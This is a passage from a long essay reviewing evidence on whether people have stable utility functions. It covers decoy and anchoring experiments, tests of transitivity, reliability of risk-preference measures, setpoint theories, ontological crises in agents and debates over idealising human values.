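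These results are strong evidence against expected utility if response times depend on strength of preference, as the method assumes. They don't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found so little effect with valuations. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suspect that errors in valuations are lopsided and hide the effect. Another possibility is that people violate independence when they choose but not when they state valuations, in which case their preferences over gambles would depend on how they are asked.

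The utilities of the sums of money could still be stable. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight that differs from its probability. Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount but treats an 80% chance as 0.7, a 25% chance as 0.28 and a 20% chance as 0.25. She prefers a certain 16 francs to an 80% chance of 21 francs (0.7 × 21 = 14.7), but she prefers a 20% chance of 21 francs (0.25 × 21 = 5.25) to a 25% chance of 16 francs (0.28 × 16 = 4.48). Her values for the outcomes never change, and the contradiction comes from how she combines them with probabilities. But her choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so her evaluations of gambles don't form the kind of utility function that the strong conclusion requires.

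### Decoys and arbitrary prices

A utility function also assigns each option the same number when another option is added to the list. People's choices seem to violate this when the added option is a decoy, meaning one that is clearly worse than another option on the list. In *Predictably Irrational* (2008), the psychologist Dan Ariely describes showing 100 students a real set of subscription offers from *The Economist*: online access for $59, the print edition for $125, and both together for $125. Sixteen students chose online access, 84 chose both, and nobody chose the decoy, print alone. When Ariely removed print alone from the list, 68 of 100 students chose online access and only 32 chose both.

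Noise doesn't easily explain this, because an extra option should take customers away from the existing options, not send more customers to one of them. Divisive normalisation alone can't explain the switch either, since it preserves the order of the options. The print edition may have made the combined offer look like a bargain, or given students an easy reason to choose it.

Decoys often fail when the options are more realistic. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the effect appears mostly when experimenters describe options with numbers, and usually disappears when people see pictures or taste the products. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of 91 attempts produced a reliable effect. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who discovered the effect, replied that it occurs only when people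 notice that the decoy is worse and don't already have a strong preference. Sales data from an online diamond retailer, which Chunhua Wu and Koray Cosguner analyzed in 2020, fit this reply. Shoppers usually overlooked the decoys, but when they noticed them, sales of the better diamonds rose. So decoys can change what people choose, but the numerical tables in the early experiments probably made decoys seem more powerful than they usually are.

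Arbitrary numbers may affect what people will pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers, which are effectively random. The students said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of six products, then stated the most they would pay. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest offered $16. But nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated bottle of wine than for an ordinary one.

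In another of their experiments, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for more than those who had considered 10 cents. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and the gap between them persisted. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness because an arbitrary number sets the level of people's prices, but their later prices are consistent with one another. An economist who saw only how one person's prices changed with the length of the noise would think that person had a stable utility function.

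If a student would pay $56 for a keyboard after seeing one number and $16 after seeing another, then his ranking of the keyboard against other things he could buy, such as a $30 dinner, has changed too. So the problem isn't just that people know how much they like things but are bad at expressing it in dollars. A utility function that covered only keyboards and trackballs might still be stable, but a person's utility function is supposed to cover dinners as well.

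The size of the effect is uncertain. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis had also found only weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods. The keyboard result is therefore not good evidence that an irrelevant number can more than triple what people will pay for most things.

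### Changeable preferences that never form a cycle

Transitivity has more support than independence. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that researchers have often mistaken changeable preferences for cyclical ones. In their example, a student regularly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places, and she chooses the nearer one. She teaches beside a different place on each of three days, so she has three rankings, each of them transitive. Taken together, her choices look like a cycle because she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

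Regenwetter and colleagues model people as having some mixture of transitive rankings, with one ranking in force at any moment. If P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, any such mixture satisfies

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

Jim's adviser just meets this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, and the library over the coffee shop, 90% of the time each, but the alumni centre over the coffee shop only 70% of the time. His sum is 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings can explain his choices, even though he looks more consistent than she does. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed many sets of choices by people and animals, including some from experiments designed to produce cycles, and found violations no more often than they would expect by chance.

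However, defending transitivity this way means giving up the claim that each person has a single ranking. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would also pass the test, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. We can recover a single utility function for the adviser by including her location in the outcome, because we know where she teaches and that she dislikes walking. When we don't know what makes a person's rankings change, a mixture of rankings describes the instability but doesn't explain it.

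Other researchers allow for slips as well as changes of mind, and some of them also find few real cycles. *Risky decision making* describes a test that used these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of $96 | Other prizes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $14 (5%), $12 (5%) |
| B | 90% | $12 (10%) |
| C | 85% | $90 (5%), $12 (10%) |

A improves on B, and B improves on C, by replacing some chance of a smaller prize with the same chance of a larger one. Many undergraduates still choose C over A. If they also chose the better option in the two simpler comparisons, their preferences would form a cycle. But when the researchers estimated how often people made errors, they found that very few, if any, had truly intransitive preferences. People also chose C over A less often as the experiment went on, which suggests that the choice was often a mistake.

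In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to reach a different conclusion. If cycles came from noise, they should usually involve some slow choices, because people choose slowly when they are nearly indifferent. In one dataset, participants' majority choices formed cycles in about 21% of the cases where a cycle was possible, and in 54% of those cycles every choice was fast. In another dataset, the figures were 15% and 90%. A formal test like the one they used for the Allais choices confirmed that some of the cycles were real, even allowing for the possibility that people switch between several transitive rankings.

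Most of these cycles came from chains of small compromises. For example, someone repeatedly accepts a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning. Then she chooses the first gamble over the last, accepting a much lower chance of winning for a much larger prize. The priority heuristic predicts a cycle in the opposite direction for such gambles, so it can't explain this example. Real cycles therefore seem to exist, but mostly in gambles where people must trade one feature off against another. Most sets of majority choices that could have formed a cycle did not.

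### How nearly choices fit some utility function

A person who slips once in a hundred choices fails a strict test, so economists also measure how badly their choices fail. Suppose a woman has 100 tokens to spend before a coin toss. Each pound paid out if the coin lands heads costs 1 token, and each pound paid out if it lands tails costs 2. She buys £20 on heads and £40 on tails. Then the prices swap, and she buys £40 on heads and £20 on tails.

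On the first occasion, the later purchase would have cost 80 tokens, so she could have bought it with 20 tokens left over. By turning it down, she indicated that she prefers £20 and £40 to the later purchase. On the second occasion, the earlier purchase would also have cost 80 tokens, so she indicated the opposite preference. No utility function that always assigns higher utility to more money can fit both choices.

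The consistency index, which economists call the critical cost efficiency index, measures how much we would have to shrink her budgets to remove the contradiction. With fewer than 80 tokens, she could not have afforded the alternative on either occasion, so her index is 0.8. An index of 1 means that some utility function fits all her choices perfectly. Economists interpret the index as a limit on how much money a person wastes by being inconsistent.

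In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman had 1,182 Dutch adults each make 25 choices of this kind. The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the index had, on average, 15% to 19% more household wealth.

Most people therefore come fairly close to maximising some utility function. But a person can score an index of 1 just by following a simple rule, such as always buying equal amounts on heads and tails, or always spending everything on heads even though heads and tails are equally likely. The function also need not satisfy the independence axiom. More importantly, everyone made all 25 choices in the same format, so the experiment could not test whether a different format would have produced a different function.

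We may not learn much about a person from her score either. Nitsch (2022) reports that measurements of individual rationality had low reliability in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants in total. Their choices could still have been consistent. If nearly everyone scores about 0.9, small errors are enough to change how people rank, even though each person stays about as consistent as before.

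### Constructed preferences

Lichtenstein and Slovic interpreted the reversals as evidence that preferences are constructed, meaning that people work out a preference when asked rather than retrieve a stored value. In Hayden and Niv's account of this view, people choose among the options in front of them without first putting each one on a common scale. Any consistency in their choices may arise because this process tends to settle on the same answer.

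Even if the brain calculates values on demand, as Pollock proposed, those values could still be consistent. They threaten the strong conclusion only if the brain's method of calculating them depends on the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic's evidence suggests that it does, because the prize dominates when people name a price for a bet but not when they choose between bets.

Attention may be part of the reason. Eye-tracking researchers report that the task affects whether people look more at probabilities or at amounts. Hayden and Niv say that experimenters can make people prefer an item just by directing attention to it or inducing them to choose it. They warn that counting such influences as part of an option's value would reconcile utility with these findings only by making it circular, which redescribing the outcomes can also do.

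### Fixed payoffs and shifting attention

Decision field theory offers one explanation of how choices could change while the evaluations stay fixed. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Kaj Sotala builds the theory up from expected utility one assumption at a time. Suppose option A is worth 200 if the market falls and −200 if it rises, while option B is worth −500 if the market falls and 500 if it rises. The payoffs are Sotala's, but the market and its probabilities are added here. If the chance of a fall is 40%, the expected utility of A is 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 200 = −40 and that of B is −0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 500 = 100, so someone who maximises expected utility always takes B.

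In decision field theory, each time the chooser thinks about a fall, support for A grows by 700, the difference between the two payoffs. Each time she thinks about a rise, support for B grows by the same amount. Suppose she thinks about a fall 40% of the time, in line with its probability, and decides as soon as one option is far enough ahead. The table gives her chance of choosing A in this case and when a worrying headline makes her think about a fall 55% of the time, although she still believes its probability is 40%.

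| Lead needed to decide | 40% of attention on a fall | 55% of attention on a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 40% | 55% |
| 2,100 | 23% | 65% |
| 3,500 | 12% | 73% |

She sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, even though her payoffs stay the same. Without the headline, needing a larger lead before she chooses makes her more consistent and brings her closer to maximizing expected utility. Her past choices can also give one option a head start. If she needs a lead of 2,100 and A starts 700 ahead because she has usually chosen it before, her chance of choosing A rises from 23% to 39%.

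In later stages of the theory, early and late impressions can count differently, and consequences can attract more attention as commitment approaches, with attention to bad ones rising more steeply than attention to good ones. Suppose a woman is invited to give a speech, and the applause is worth 10 to her and the nerves −12. Months ahead, she might give half weight to the applause and a fifth to the nerves, so the speech seems worth 5 − 2.4 = 2.6, and she accepts. The night before, she gives both full weight, so the speech seems worth −2, and she wants to cancel.

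Sotala had come across the theory two days before writing and did not vouch for its accuracy. One commenter defended utility functions by arguing that simple economic models predict behaviour quite well, for instance that people buy less of something when its price rises. Sotala agreed that a utility function can be a useful simplification in some situations. Another commenter wondered why, if people lack utility functions, nobody on the forum had got rich by trading against their inconsistencies, then suggested that most people turn down clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick.

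Sotala also acknowledged that someone could treat the wandering attention as a limitation of the chooser, whose real utility function is the one she would follow with unlimited time to think. But the table shows that when the headline skews her attention, thinking for longer makes her more likely to choose A, the option with the lower expected utility, so longer deliberation is a flawed test. If a reversal survives careful thought, as it did for many of the men who played Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets for money, this doesn't prove that the evaluations themselves have changed, because the presentation may have kept steering their attention in the same direction.

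To find out whether the instability lies in evaluation or in choice, an experimenter would have to measure the two separately. She could ask people to rank the individual payoffs under both presentations, record what they look at while choosing, and then redirect their attention. If the ranking stays the same and the choices follow attention, the instability lies in the choice. If people rank guaranteed outcomes differently after a change in wording, and both descriptions are complete, the instability is more likely to lie in the evaluation. The keyboard prices are closer to this second case because the students faced no gamble, although an arbitrary number might also have changed which features of the keyboard they thought about.

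Even decision field theory, at least in the 1993 version that Sotala summarises, assumes that payoffs stay fixed over time. Under the theory, a person might give an outcome too little attention beforehand, but she would value it the same amount whenever it happened. Sotala thinks we know this is false.

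## Whether preferences last over time and through changes of belief

Most people would agree with Sotala that what we value changes over the years. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should instead treat tastes as the same from year to year, and even from person to person, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and skills.

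People who listen to a lot of music often come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker explain this without a change in taste. They argue that people want musical appreciation, which they produce from concerts, time and skill at listening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evening at a concert costs a woman £30 in money and time. As a beginner she gets one unit of appreciation from it, so a unit costs her £30. After years of practice she gets three, so a unit costs £10. She goes to more concerts for the same reason that people buy more bread when it gets cheaper, and the utility she assigns to appreciation hasn't changed.

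If economists inferred her skill from how many concerts she attends, this account could explain any change in her attendance. A change in behaviour counts against the claim only if prices, incomes and skills, measured separately, don't explain it. Suppose she stops going although tickets are cheaper, she has more money and free time, and she can follow a symphony as well as ever. The simplest explanation is that she likes music less.

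Some tests of this kind support the claim that preferences are stable. *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) describes a study in which low-income Americans were more impatient for money before payday than after it, probably because they were short of cash. They were no more impatient for other rewards before payday, and they took the same risks.

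### Asking the same people again

A more direct test is to give people the same choices months or years apart. Researchers usually report the correlation between the two sets of answers, which is 1 if the second answers follow exactly from the first and 0 if the first don't help predict the second. A recession that makes everyone more cautious by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. This is convenient for comparing people, but it means the correlation can be 1 even though everyone's utility function has changed.

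Chuang and Schechter collected earlier results for attitudes to risk, for time preferences (how much people will give up to get money sooner) and for social preferences such as generosity and trust:

| Preference | All reported correlations | Studies with at least 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | −0.38 to 0.68 | 0.13 to 0.55 |
| Time | 0.004 to 0.75 | 0.09 to 0.68 |
| Social | −0.15 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.28 (one study) |

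Most of the correlations are positive, but none reaches 0.8, which *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives as a benchmark for a reliable measure. The published figures may also be too high, because researchers are less likely to write up a study that finds no correlation, and journals are more likely to reject it.

Chuang and Schechter also followed households in rural Paraguay between 2002 and 2010. People's answers to survey questions about social preferences were very stable, but their choices in experiments were not. The correlations between years were close to zero for risk preferences, and larger but imprecise for time and social preferences. If tastes are fixed, as Stigler and Becker argue, changes in people's circumstances should explain the changes in their choices. But lost income, illness and theft had little effect, except that households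 hit by illness tended to give less away. This is a problem for their view unless the choices were mostly noise. That is possible, because half the participants had no more than about five years of schooling and may have found the experiments confusing.

Other researchers have found more stability. *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (2013) reports that two choice tasks were highly reliable and that people's results were very stable over time. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2016), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, found that these measures were very stable in the aggregate between 2013 and 2015, although aggregate results can stay the same when changes in individuals' preferences offset each other.

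### What noise does to a correlation

A low correlation doesn't show that anyone's preferences have changed. Suppose we ask a large group of people for the lowest price at which they would sell a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing. Their true prices average £40, with a standard deviation of £5, and never change. But people find the question hard, so each answer misses the true price by a random amount with a standard deviation of £8.66. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the correlation between their first and second answers is

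variance of true prices / (variance of true prices + variance of noise) = 25 / (25 + 75) = 0.25

If the prices and the errors are normally distributed, someone who gave an above-average price the first time has only a 58% chance of doing so again. If the noise were £4 instead, the correlation would be 25 / (25 + 16) = 0.61, and the chance would be 71%.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 risk measures from 579,114 people to estimate reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. Reliability averaged 0.25 for behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, 0.61 for questionnaires about people's willingness to take risks, and 0.60 for questions about how often people do risky things, such as drinking or smoking.

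To separate noise from real change, Bagaïni and colleagues looked at how correlations fall as the gap between measurements grows. Noise lowers a correlation as much over a month as over ten years, while a gradual change in preferences lowers it more over ten years. In the example with a reliability of 0.61, if people's true prices ten years apart had a correlation of 0.8, their answers would have a correlation of 0.61 × 0.8 = 0.49. The correlations for questionnaires started fairly high and fell substantially, while those for behavioural tasks started low and fell less. So the low correlations for tasks come mostly from noise, while those for questionnaires reflect some real change and a good deal of long-term stability.

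But this method counts any random variation between sessions as noise. If people construct a new preference each time, as Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested, the results could look the same as if people had a fixed preference that researchers measured badly.

Combining measurements reduces noise. If everyone priced ten similar gambles and made independent errors, the variance of the noise in their average price would fall from 75 to 7.5, and the correlation would rise from 0.25 to 0.77. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) combined measurements in a more sophisticated way in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk taking and extracted a general factor, a score for what many of the measures had in common. When they retested 109 of the participants six months later, the general factor had a retest reliability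 of 0.85, according to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*.

That factor came from how people described themselves, and it also helped to account for real activities such as smoking. The behavioural tasks had an average correlation of only 0.06 with the questionnaires and 0.08 with each other. Noise alone probably doesn't explain these low correlations, because Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. The tasks and the questionnaires may measure different things.

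Bagaïni and colleagues suggest several reasons why questionnaires give steadier results than tasks. Someone who rates her general willingness to take risks can draw on memories of many occasions, while a task records a few decisions in an unusual, tightly controlled situation. Her choices in the task may also depend on how good she is with numbers. But a steady answer need not come from a steady evaluation of outcomes. Questions about smoking had a reliability of 0.91, perhaps partly because of addiction. A woman who thinks of herself as cautious could also give the same answer every year out of habit. The questionnaires are good evidence that some people remain more cautious than others over time, but a utility function would also have to specify how much each person values money, health and everything else.

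### Hunger, thirst and other states

Some changes in preference are real but temporary. In one experiment that Chuang and Schechter mention, raising levels of the stress hormone cortisol in randomly chosen people made them more averse to risk, although their incomes and skills presumably had not changed. Hunger is a more familiar example, as with the soup before and after lunch. A fixed utility function can allow for hunger if the outcomes include the person's bodily state.

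Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, describe how such a function might work. They build on an older theory that animals act to bring internal quantities, such as body temperature, towards desired levels called setpoints. If θᵢ is a person's current level of quantity i and θᵢ* is its setpoint, her distance from where she wants to be is, in a simple version of their formula,

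δ = √ Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The value of an action is the amount by which it reduces the distance δ, which is δ before the action minus δ after it. Suppose a woman's setpoints for food and water are both 10, a meal raises her food level by 3, and a drink raises her water level by 3.

| Food level | Water level | Value of a meal | Value of a drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

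A thirsty person prefers a drink to a meal, but once she has drunk enough she prefers the meal. Her ranking has reversed, but we can describe both preferences with one unchanging utility function, which gives each bodily state a utility of −δ. Juechems and Summerfield stress that value has many dimensions and question whether the brain uses a common currency, but their formula still combines the dimensions into one number.

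The evidence for the theory is preliminary. In one experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. They tended to restore the balance when one animal fell behind, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with how much each choice restored it. But they earned more by keeping the numbers balanced, so the experiment doesn't show that people seek balance when nobody pays them for it.

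Some findings don't fit a fixed function of food and present hunger. Juechems and Summerfield cite an experiment in which animals preferred food they had previously eaten while hungry, even when they were full. Such a function should give the foods the same value if they are otherwise alike. The animals might have relied on a stored value that was too high, like the rat with the poisoned cheese. Animals also keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour.

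Juechems and Summerfield extend their theory to goals such as financial security or a career. A student who has decided to become a lawyer studies for her exams because it brings her closer to that goal. If she later decides to become a musician, her setpoint has moved and her utility function has changed. We could say both careers were means to something more basic, such as status, but we would need evidence that she had wanted status all along. Juechems and Summerfield think setpoints for food and water are probably innate, but they admit they don't know how people acquire the others. They suspect the process is partly arbitrary and influenced by friends and advertising. So the theory gives a reason to expect stable values for bodily needs, but not for most of the goals people plan their lives around.

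A defender of stable utility could treat every change in preference as a change of state. Juechems and Summerfield find this harder to accept for moods and moral attitudes than for hunger. A hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian, but if being a vegetarian is just another state, then converting to vegetarianism doesn't change a person's utility function, and neither does any other change of values. The claim that utility functions are stable is then true whatever people do, as it was when each outcome included the list of options.

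Hunger differs from a change in convictions because we can measure it without looking at what someone chooses. If we know when she last ate, we can predict that she will want soup again by evening. People also plan for the two differently. A woman who is full will still buy food for tomorrow because she expects to be hungry then. But a vegetarian who learned that she would lose her convictions next year probably wouldn't book a steak dinner for that time, and she might try to keep her convictions instead. The first woman plans using the values she will have later, while the vegetarian uses the values she has now. This is a reason to count hunger as part of the outcome and the loss of convictions as a change in the utility function.

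### When the world model changes

When a forecast of rain makes someone take an umbrella, her beliefs about rain change but her utilities for getting wet and staying dry do not. It is harder to keep beliefs and utilities separate if she discovers that the things she cared about don't exist. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of the world, including the states the world could be in. If its utility function is defined over one set of states and it comes to believe in another, it can't evaluate anything until it translates the function to the new states. For example, a machine might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If someone replaces its model with one from quantum physics that contains no atoms, its utility function has nothing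 to apply to.

De Blanc's solution is to match each new state with old ones and use the old utilities. If φ(t|s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t, the new utility of s is

U′(s) = Σ φ(t|s) U(t)

where the sum runs over the old states. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

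De Blanc used a program to look for translations that let each model stand in for the other. If we translate a new square into the old model, take a step there and translate back, we should end up close to where the step would have led in the new model. The two models should also predict the same view. The best translation it found was roughly this:

| New square | Matching old square | New utility |
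|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore walks to the right end, which seems sensible. But the fourth square of the old corridor was both "the right end" and "three steps from the left end". If the agent had wanted the second, it should now stop one square short. The old utility function only assigned a 1 to the fourth square, so it doesn't determine which description mattered.

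Colthurst (2013) describes a similar problem for an agent that believes there are ten positions, each worth its own number, and then finds that there are a hundred. If it rounds each new position down to an old one, utility stays flat for ten positions and then jumps, although a steady rise seems more natural. A commenter replied that de Blanc's method can avoid the jumps because it averages over old states. If the four old squares had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. But Colthurst's broader point still holds. An agent can translate its old utility function in many ways, and to choose between them it needs further preferences about what the new one should be like, for instance that it should be smooth or simple.

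Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, applies the idea to people. Our everyday models divide the world into ourselves, other people and "dumb matter", and they treat pain as a property of a person. None of these is basic in physics, yet people who study physics still care about their children. Wei Dai thinks they keep their old models and values, and use the new physics only to improve certain predictions. An engineer might use quantum mechanics to design a chip and still think of her daughter as a person. Her values survive because the part of her model that they depend on has hardly changed. Wei Dai doubts that this would work in a future where people could have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds, and he thinks there may be no principled way to translate our values into a new model.

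LessWrong's entry on *ontological crisis* gives losing faith in God as its example of such a crisis in people. Wei Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, because a world without gods is just a world in which the number of gods is zero. A commenter on his post suggested a harder case, in which someone has always put avoiding God's displeasure before everything else. Her other concerns would make almost no difference to her choices while she believed, but would decide all of them once she stopped. Even if those concerns never changed, an observer could have learned very little about them before she lost her faith.

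Another commenter distinguished between learning that something isn't fundamental and learning that it isn't real. Apples are made of atoms, but they still exist. Someone who cares about people's souls and then stops believing in souls has a worse problem. She might decide that she had really valued thought and love, which she used to attribute to souls, and care about minds instead. She might drop the concern and keep her other values. Or she might conclude that nothing matters. All three could be consistent with everything she chose as a believer.

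If she could have correctly predicted what she would value in a world without souls, we could say that her utility function already covered such worlds and only her beliefs changed. If she could not have predicted this at all, her old function was incomplete, and she had to add to it after her beliefs changed.

### Values for events instead of complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) thinks the problem comes from assuming that utilities are assigned to complete descriptions of the physical world. He prefers a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to events it can think about, such as "we have a picnic on Saturday". The agent never has to evaluate a complete world, and complete descriptions may not exist, because it might always be possible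 to add more detail.

The utilities have to fit together. If A and B can't both happen, the utility of "A or B" is an average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose a dry picnic is worth 10 to someone, a wet one is worth 2, and a picnic has a 75% chance of being dry. The picnic is then worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. If she thinks of wasps, she can divide the dry picnic into one with wasps, worth 6, and one without, worth 11. With a 20% chance of wasps, the dry picnic is still worth 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 11 = 10, so the picnic as a whole is still worth 8. Learning about atoms need not change her values either, because it gives her more events to think about and "picnic" remains one of them.

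Demski's approach also avoids a difficulty with worlds that go on forever. In one of his examples, you gain 10 if you ever press a button and lose 10 if you never do. Someone who checked a complete world day by day might never find out what it was worth. But if you think you have a 90% chance of pressing the button eventually, you can value putting it off today at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Pressing it now is worth 10, so it is the better choice.

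Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function. He finds it much easier to believe that they have expectations about events, and thinks something similar might be true of neurons. His view is close to Pollock's view that people store values for simple things and add to them as they learn.

Demski acknowledges that the utilities are hard to keep consistent. If the chance of wasps were 50%, dry picnics with and without wasps would average 8.5, not 10. The woman would have to revise at least one of her numbers, and the new number could be inconsistent with her values for other events that include picnics. Demski doesn't think people's actual expectations will satisfy the framework's axioms.

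It also becomes harder to tell whether someone's values are stable. If the chance of rain rises to 50%, the value she places on the picnic falls from 8 to 6. We can explain this without a change in her values, because dry and wet picnics are still worth 10 and 2 to her. But those numbers are averages too, and they would change if her beliefs about wasps did. If she can always divide events further, we never reach a list of outcomes whose utilities are independent of her beliefs.

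A reviewer of Demski's post agreed that changes of ontology are a problem but thought the framework offered only a hint of a solution, because Demski hadn't explained how an agent should form its events or revise their utilities. The framework seems to work better for concepts like apples than for concepts like souls. Suppose a believer values "my grandmother is at peace" at 9.1, because she gives a 90% chance to heaven, worth 10, and a 10% chance to a peaceful end without an afterlife, worth 1. If she stops believing in heaven, the value falls to 1. But if she had never considered a peaceful end without an afterlife, the formula can't supply that value, and she would have to work it out then.

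## Whether a person's utility function is a fact or an idealisation

If people have to work out some of their values as they go, no one will find a complete utility function by measuring them. A utility function might still be a useful idealisation, like the frictionless plane in physics. A physicist who ignores friction will calculate that a block on a 30° slope accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. With a little friction the true figure might be 4.5, and if she needs a better answer she can measure the friction and allow for it.

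A descriptive idealisation ignores small departures from a pattern. The idealised reading of a utility function involves a normative idealisation, which describes what a person would prefer if her mistakes were removed. A function that succeeds as one may fail as the other. Suppose a woman smoked on 350 days last year and abstained on 15. A function that ranks smoking above abstaining matches her behaviour on 96% of days, so a tobacco company can ignore the other 15. But those may have been the days when she was thinking most clearly about her lungs. If careful thought would lead her to give up smoking, the opposite ranking is the better normative idealisation, although it matches her behaviour on only 4% of days.

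### Muehlhauser's hidden utility function

In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, suggested that the normative idealisation might correspond to a real part of the brain. He started from Dayan's distinction between model-based, model-free and Pavlovian evaluation. People may violate the axioms because these systems value the same options differently and all influence choice. The model-based system looks most like a utility function. Muehlhauser thought that on reflection he might embrace its preferences as his values and reject the outputs of the other systems, which evolved because they need less computation. If so, a person has a utility function, but her habits and reflexes obscure it.

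The rat with the poisoned cheese is a good case for this view, because only an out-of-date record keeps it pressing the lever. But Muehlhauser wrote that nobody yet knew whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function. Dayan's work, which he quotes, doesn't settle this. Dayan points out that the three systems could choose differently even if they shared a single "Platonic" utility function, but he supposes such a function for the sake of argument.

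There is evidence that planning is inconsistent too. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Pugh's theory left open whether people value Thursday's dinner by Thursday's hunger or by Monday's. These workers seem to have relied partly on how hungry they were when they chose.

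Habits also cannot easily explain people's answers to the disease problem or the Allais choices. Most people had never faced these options, so they hadn't learned from experience how well each turned out. And if attention shifts between payoffs, as in the theory Sotala described, even a planner with fixed values will sometimes contradict herself. Removing habits and reflexes would therefore leave many of the inconsistencies.

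People who reflected on their habits and reflexes would probably not disown all of them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of brushing your teeth in the morning, which most people do out of habit. The habit saves effort and usually leads to the same action that careful planning would. When a habit and a plan conflict, the plan may be the one that is mistaken. Someone who means to work every evening but keeps drifting off to see friends might decide that she had planned too much work. Reflection is also biased towards the model-based system, because it consists largely of imagining outcomes and comparing them, which is what that system does.

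Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, had a similar worry. He had proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. A single coherent system in the brain would make this much easier, which made him suspicious of the idea. He worried that keeping only that system might discard love and friendship, if they turned out to belong to the other two.

For example, a woman's friend is in hospital. When she plans, she values the help she could offer at 2 and the lost evening at −3, for a total of −1. But the thought of her friend draws her there with a strength of 4, and she goes. If that pull comes from the Pavlovian system, following her "hidden" utility function would mean staying at home, and few people would call that a correction. Nobody has shown either that affection works this way or that the model-based system contains all of it.

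One commenter on Muehlhauser's post asked where the model-based system gets its ultimate goals. Another later suggested that they come from the Pavlovian system, whose innate responses supply the basic values from which people learn more abstract ones. This resembles Pollock's view that learned values begin with hunger, pain and other bodily states. If the suggestion is right, the model-based system would have no goals without the other systems.

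A defender could keep what the planner learns from these systems and reject only their direct influence on action. Hershberger's chicks would still want food, but they would stop chasing a cup that retreats. The woman would visit her friend because she had learned how much the friendship matters to her. This revision is sensible, but it gives up the idea that one part of the brain already contains the person's utility function. Someone would have to assemble the function from several systems and decide what to keep from each.

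### Removing the mistakes

Many economists try to recover a person's true preferences by removing the errors from her choices, a method called preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudges", want to make people better off by their own standards. They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

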